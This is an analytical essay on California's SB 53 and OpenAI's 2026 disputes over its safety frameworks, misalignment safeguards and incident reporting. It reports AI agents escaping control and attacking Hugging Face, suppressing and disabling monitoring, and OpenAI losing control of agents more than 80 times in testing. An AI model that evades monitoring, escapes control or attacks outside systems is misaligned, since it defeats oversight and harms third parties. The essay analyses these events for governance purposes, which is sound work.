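On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company said in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it was treating a model as "High" for cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". It was not sure the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out.

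The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI listed security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment if its own staff used the model on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who supervise it.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that this broke SB 53 because a developer's safety commitments were now legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

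OpenAI did not claim to have the disputed safeguards. In the system card, it described a system that monitors the company's internal use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. In the same section, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

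### Testing the two readings

The dispute is over one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework, which describes a risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The risk described is that a model might get round OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column lists "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, without the condition about long-range autonomy.

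OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards address a risk, so if only autonomous models pose that risk, other models don't need them. A second table lists long-range autonomy among the subjects OpenAI was still researching, with a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response.

But that second table also counts against OpenAI. On its most natural reading, it already requires the report whenever an autonomous model is rated High in any category, such as biology. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, its extra requirement would add very little.

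At least one outsider read the row without the condition long before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted a High rating in cybersecurity as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, though it added "probably".

An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that the risk of misalignment is under control, including tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. So the framework already covered models without autonomy, but OpenAI had to demonstrate that a model lacked it.

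| What is known about the model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that it can act autonomously | OpenAI needs safeguards | OpenAI needs safeguards |
| Tests show that it cannot | The tests satisfy the requirement | No requirement |
| Nobody can reliably tell | OpenAI needs safeguards | No requirement |

The readings lead to different answers only in the last row, which describes OpenAI's position in February. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

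The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out long cyber operations. But OpenAI's own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tested for sabotage, warned that the model's growing abilities could weaken safety arguments based on what it can't do. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

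OpenAI also assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model was not autonomous even though it could not properly test for autonomy.

The text therefore supports the Midas Project's position. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it originally intended. But if unwritten intentions could override a published framework, the state could hardly ever show that a developer had broken its framework.

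Under SB 53, OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before the launch and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Instead it explained the clause in the system card and promised clearer wording in later versions.

It is harder to say whether this was an honest misreading. The interpretation saved OpenAI work during a launch, which is typical of strategic reading. But OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and its cautious cybersecurity rating had created more work for it. Under SB 53, the answer mainly affects the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

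### Three releases without risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four kinds of risk and sorts most of them into three tiers of increasing danger.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards mentions a tier or has a section for any of the four risks. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

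How much this omission matters depends on the risk.

| Risk in the new framework | Tiers it defines | Nearest equivalent in the older framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 nearly repeat the definitions of High and Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 repeat High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
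| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Levels for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for evading human control |

The complaint about cyber offence is weak because readers can infer the tier from the published rating. A model rated Critical must be in Tier 3, so the report omitted little more than a label. The complaint about manipulation is also weak, because OpenAI had defined no tiers for it.

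Loss of control is the serious omission. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by people or software reading its reasoning. The older framework treats deception and undermining safeguards as research subjects and assigns them no levels, so readers cannot determine a model's tier from published ratings.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", but the same section states that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise such assessments and their results when it releases a model. If OpenAI made the estimate for Astra, it should have published a summary. If it made no estimate, it did not do what its framework says it does, unless it could show that an estimate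 was impracticable.

### One document for the law and another for decisions

In September, OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had already said almost the same in May, when it announced the new framework.

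There are sensible reasons to have two documents. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall well below the framework's threshold, so the older framework could not satisfy the law without changes. The Preparedness Framework also covers models that SB 53 does not, because its coverage doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train them.

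California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If OpenAI consults another document to decide whether to release a model, the legal framework describes its decisions but does not govern them. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The Attorney General could test this by requesting the records of that review for Astra. If nobody recorded a tier for loss of control, that would be good evidence that the legal framework played no part in the decision.

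The older document is also easier to breach because it ties particular safeguards to particular levels, which is how outsiders could notice in February that some were missing. In the newer document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures but does not list which safeguards go with which tier. A lapse like February's could now breach the older framework without clearly breaching the newer one, which OpenAI names as its legal framework.

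SB 53 can still apply to OpenAI's older document, the Preparedness Framework, because the law forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The state could rely on that rule if OpenAI keeps telling the public that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its safety work while ignoring parts of it. OpenAI could then raise the good-faith defence, which would not help it if it had broken its legal framework instead.

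Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

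Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. German banks faced a similar temptation to understate risk once their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, and OpenAI faced one when it had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

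SB 53 may add to this pressure. A precise promise exposes a developer to penalties far more than a vague one does, so lawyers have a reason to keep precise promises out of the legal document. The evidence for this effect comes only from two companies with two documents each, and neither company has said it was trying to limit its liability. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because it designed the document to be easy to comply with.

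### The Hugging Face incident and the state's lawsuit

OpenAI chose to disclose that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 did not require the disclosure, according to Politico reporting that Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts.

| What a developer must report under SB 53 | Whether the July incident fits |
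|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

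The last part is open to dispute because it does not require an injury. A regulator would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI as well as escaping, and that this revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. A later disclosure may fit better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as the state's lawyers noted when they sued.

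California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, the unfair competition law and the public nuisance law. Neither its title nor its introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

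Some of the allegations still resemble breaches of SB 53. The state says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims.

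The older laws offer the state more than SB 53, which allows a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also avoids having to prove which framework was binding or what an ambiguous clause meant. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that since July it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

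Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over loss-of-control incidents. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the unfair competition law. The nonprofits could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek.

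After the July incident, some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The February dispute was about the same requirement, but it concerned staff's everyday use of a different model, so the incident does not prove that the missing safeguards would have prevented the escape. It does make OpenAI's February assumption look less safe, because the company had reasoned that the danger would come only with models more autonomous than the one it was releasing, and five months later it was testing such models.

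### OpenAI's proposal and the case for "trust but verify"

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information.

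The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It would not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else, although such an incident could give an earlier warning. It also would not settle who decides whether a developer has followed its framework, which is the question in both of OpenAI's disputes. OpenAI has an interest in a law that puts the same burden on its rivals, but that does not make the proposal a bad one. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

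*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers a broader defence of the law. It argues that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but that if they wait for evidence, people may get hurt first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the developers say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

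Since working on the report, one Carnegie writer has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The first half of their approach worked in the February dispute. OpenAI had published its framework and its system card, so a small nonprofit could compare the two and raise the alarm within five days. The second half is much weaker. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. The July incident shows the lack of information most clearly, because the law did not oblige OpenAI to report it.

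Better audits would not fix vague frameworks, because an auditor can only check whether a company did what it promised. Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, where the SEC oversees an independent board that writes the standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley audits also followed a standard that the companies had not written. By contrast, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too fast for officials to set the best standards, and that leaving the methods open makes a law stronger. A state could draw on both views by letting developers choose the tests but requiring them to state, for each tier, which safeguards must be in place before release.

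### Whether the law changed any safety work

The public accounts of these disputes from OpenAI, its critics and the state contain no evidence that any developer moved staff or money from safety work to compliance with SB 53. They also contain no evidence that the law led any developer to run a new safety test, build a new safeguard or hire more safety staff.

The law clearly produced documents. The Frontier Governance Framework is about 20 pages long, and its cyberattack and weapons tiers repeat older definitions almost word for word. Adapting it probably took little time from the people who test models, though the quarterly summaries and incident procedures add an unknown amount of continuing work. Frontier frameworks are older than the law, and the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published them voluntarily.

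OpenAI's safety work in this period has explanations other than SB 53. According to the system card, OpenAI began monitoring its internal models in about September 2025, the month California enacted the law. But OpenAI describes the monitoring as an extension of work on detecting deception that it did before releasing GPT-5. The steps it took after July followed a public embarrassment and, later, subpoenas under other laws. SB 53 may have made OpenAI more careful about what it disclosed, and the note about ambiguous wording could be an example, but OpenAI has not said so.

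The reporting the law requires will not show whether compliance displaces safety work. Developers' summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The annual reports that the state must publish from January 2027 will cover incidents and whistleblowers' complaints in anonymous form, without figures on staff or budgets. To find out, the state would have to ask each developer how many people test models and build safeguards, how many prepare documents for regulators, and how both numbers have changed since 2025.
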